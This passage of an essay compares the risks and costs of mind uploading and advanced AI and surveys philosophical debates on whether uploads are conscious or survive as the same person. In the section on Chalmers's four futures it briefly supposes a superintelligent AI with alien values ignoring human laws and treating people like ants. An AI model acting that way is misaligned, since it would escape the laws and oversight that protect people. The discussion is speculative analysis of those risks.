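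Suppose that AI first carries a 30% risk and the upload transition a 10% risk. These figures are invented. The later AI risk then has to be below 0.20/0.90, or about 22%. Uploads would have to reduce the danger from AI by more than a quarter just to make up for the danger they brought themselves. The requirement gets harder quickly as the first transition becomes riskier:

| Risk from the upload transition | Later AI risk must be below |
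|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 0% |

This comparison assumes that people can choose the order, but they can only try for uploads first, and the attempt might fail. Suppose that uploads would cut the later AI risk to 15%. With a 10% upload risk, the total risk is 23.5%, which is 6.5 percentage points lower than with AI first. If a large emulation programme has a one in ten chance of producing uploads before AI, its expected benefit is only 0.65 points. A failed programme could also raise the AI risk by helping neuromorphic AI or hurrying AI developers. If failure raised that risk by a little over 0.7 points, it would cancel the programme's expected benefit.

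So someone could think that a world with uploads first would be safer and still oppose trying to bring it about. With AI so far ahead now, the chance of uploads arriving first might be well below one in ten. The case for trying would be much stronger if governments had agreed to stop AI development.

### Uploads in a world that already has AI

If AI comes first, an upload will have to compete with it on cost. In one estimate from 2026, a single upload needs about 20,000 chips of the H100 type, which rent for $2 an hour each:

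20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

The estimate is for an upload running in real time. It assumes the program can delete a large share of the weaker synapses without harm and leave the others alone until a signal reaches them. If every synapse has to stay, the cost is about $80,000 an hour. The scan costs extra. A company that owned its chips might pay less than the rental price, but it would give up the income from renting them out.

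A senior office worker costs about $200 an hour. An upload running at human speed would cost 200 times as much, and one running five times as fast on the same chips would cost 40 times as much for each hour of work. The same 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. To write a 2,000-word memo, a model produces about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words), which cost 3 to 9 cents at prices of $10 to $30 per million. An upload who took three hours to write the same memo would use $120,000 worth of computing, more than a million times as much.

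Chips will get cheaper, and if their cost halved every two years, an upload at human speed would cost $200 an hour after about 15 years. But AI would run on the same cheaper chips, and its developers can redesign it to use fewer of them, whereas an upload has to keep reproducing a brain that evolved under different constraints.

At these prices, nobody would offer to copy Hanson's contract lawyer. Copying is profitable only if the copy earns more than its hardware costs, and AI would hold down what contract lawyers could charge. Hanson's later view that ems will win back many jobs from other AI can therefore be right only if hardware becomes at least hundreds of times cheaper and there are jobs that people do much better than AI.

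Developers might use less computing by training a smaller network to imitate the upload. The reduction could be large, because the brain's useful work may require only about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed emulation needs. But a network trained on someone's behaviour is a simulation, like the chatbot trained on the grandmother's letters, although it would have far better material to learn from. It might predict the person's next sentence very well but fail to predict how they would change their mind over a year.

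Wages could fall in much the same way even without uploads. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if AI workers multiply much faster than other kinds of capital, each additional worker produces less, and wages fall. The supply of computing power routinely doubles, while doubling the US railroad network would be very hard. Someone who lives on wages could lose them whether uploads or AI came first. Hanson advised people in both cases to own things besides their ability to work.

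The order would make more difference to the workers. In Hanson's world, they are billions of copies of people, and they presumably want rest and company. If AI comes first, the workers may be systems that have no experiences, or that have experiences nobody knows how to recognise.

### What uploading would be for

Once AI can do the work, the only reason left to upload someone is to have that particular person. One suggestion is to copy somebody trustworthy many times and have the copies supervise AI. One forecast is that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of them would run about 20 uploads. For the same money, and without having to destroy anybody's brain, a government could employ thousands of living supervisors and give them AI tools.

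Uploads might not be trustworthy either. An imperfect upload of a sensible person could behave as if drunk. Developers can also test an AI system more freely than they could ethically test a person.

Another suggestion is to study an upload as a working example of human values, so that AI developers have something to copy. This would need only a few uploads. However, each would show the values of only one person, and researchers can already interview and observe as many living people as they like. An upload would add a complete record of what happens in the brain while the person makes a decision. That record might be valuable, but it would probably come too late to affect the first superhuman AI.

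Uploads could matter more if governments halted AI development soon after AGI and used the pause to make them. If making them took 12 months and the agreement to pause had a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month, the pause would have about a 35% chance of lasting long enough.

None of this affects someone who wants to upload in order to go on living. Their upload doesn't need to be worth its cost as a worker, though someone still has to pay for the chips that run it.

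### Four places for people

Chalmers thinks people could end up in one of four positions in a world with superhuman AI. They could die out. They could live in isolation, with little or no contact with the AI, perhaps because one side lived in a virtual world. They could share a world with it as inferiors. Or they could integrate by becoming superintelligent themselves.

He prefers integration. Extinction would be bad for people, and isolation would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority might not work at all, because AI would think so much faster than people do. He also worries that inferiority would make human lives less significant, even if the AI cared about human happiness above everything else.

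His argument against inferiority is the weakest of these. Most people already know that others can do nearly everything better, yet they don't usually conclude that their lives are insignificant. In *The Age of Em*, biological humans live somewhat like today's retirees, who no longer earn wages but are rarely killed or robbed by younger people.

Retirees are safe partly because the law protects them, and Chalmers doubts that it would protect people from superintelligent AI. Hanson argued in 2009 that AI obeying the law matters more than AI sharing human values. Chalmers replies that an AI with very different values and far more power would have little reason to obey human laws. Its own laws might protect people no better than ours protect ants. Whether people could tolerate being inferior to AI therefore depends more on the AI's values than on their pride.

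Uploading would be only the first step towards integration, because a faster copy of a human mind would still be inferior to a superintelligence. The upload would have to enhance its mind, perhaps until little of the human design was left. Chalmers thinks a person could survive this if the components changed one at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the one before.

The order of arrival affects who controls that process. If uploads came first, enhanced people might become the first superhuman minds. If AI came first, people would probably need its help to catch up, and would get it only if the AI valued their enhancement.

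### Gradual replacement or destructive copying

Integration would be worthless to someone who died in the scan, or whose upload had no experiences. Chalmers thinks a good enough upload would be conscious, based on a thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time. The philosopher and biologist Massimo Pigliucci disagrees in *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis* (2014). He thinks consciousness may depend on living material, and compares it to photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate without making any sugar.

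Chalmers accepts that a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates, as a simulated rainstorm lacks wetness. But a simulated computer really computes, because computing depends only on how the parts are organised. He and Pigliucci disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. An upload's testimony could not settle this, since a good copy would say it was conscious whichever of them was right.

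A conscious upload would not necessarily be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not save him.

In his two test cases for survival, the copy seems to be somebody else if the scan leaves the original brain unharmed, but the person seems to survive if the brain is replaced gradually.

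Chalmers builds an argument for destructive uploading by speeding up gradual replacement. If a person survives when surgeons replace 1% of the brain every month for 100 months, it is hard to see why doing it in hours or minutes would be different in principle. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

The two cases can't both be a reliable guide to destructive uploading. An optimist can treat the copy made by a harmless scan as a case of fission, in which the person survives in two bodies, though this leaves unclear which of them owns the person's property. A pessimist can say that slow replacement preserves the person only because it has intermediate stages, so a sudden jump does not. In *The Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012), Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider support the pessimist on the sudden jump, arguing that people, like other physical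 objects, follow continuous paths through space, while a scan only sends information to a computer somewhere else.

In the 2009 survey, philosophers' views on teletransportation varied with their theory of what a person is. Among those who thought that survival depends on psychological continuity, 67% regarded teletransportation as survival and 22% as death. Among those who thought it depends on the living organism, the figures were 12% and 70%. Better scanners would not change either group's mind, because both can agree on every physical fact about the copy.

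Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He would happily undergo a gradual one if the alternative was staying in an increasingly slow biological body. But destructive uploading will probably come first. Laboratories already fix, slice and image dead tissue, whereas gradual uploading would need tiny machines that could learn the behaviour of each living neuron and take its place. People who trust only the gradual method might have to wait until long after the first destructive upload, giving AI more time to surpass them.

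Some of them would die while waiting. Chalmers suggests that they could have their brains preserved at low temperature, though nobody knows whether this keeps enough information to rebuild a mind. Anyone who arranges it now has to decide whether to let a future laboratory scan the brain destructively as soon as that is possible, or instruct it to wait until it can revive the brain and replace it slowly.
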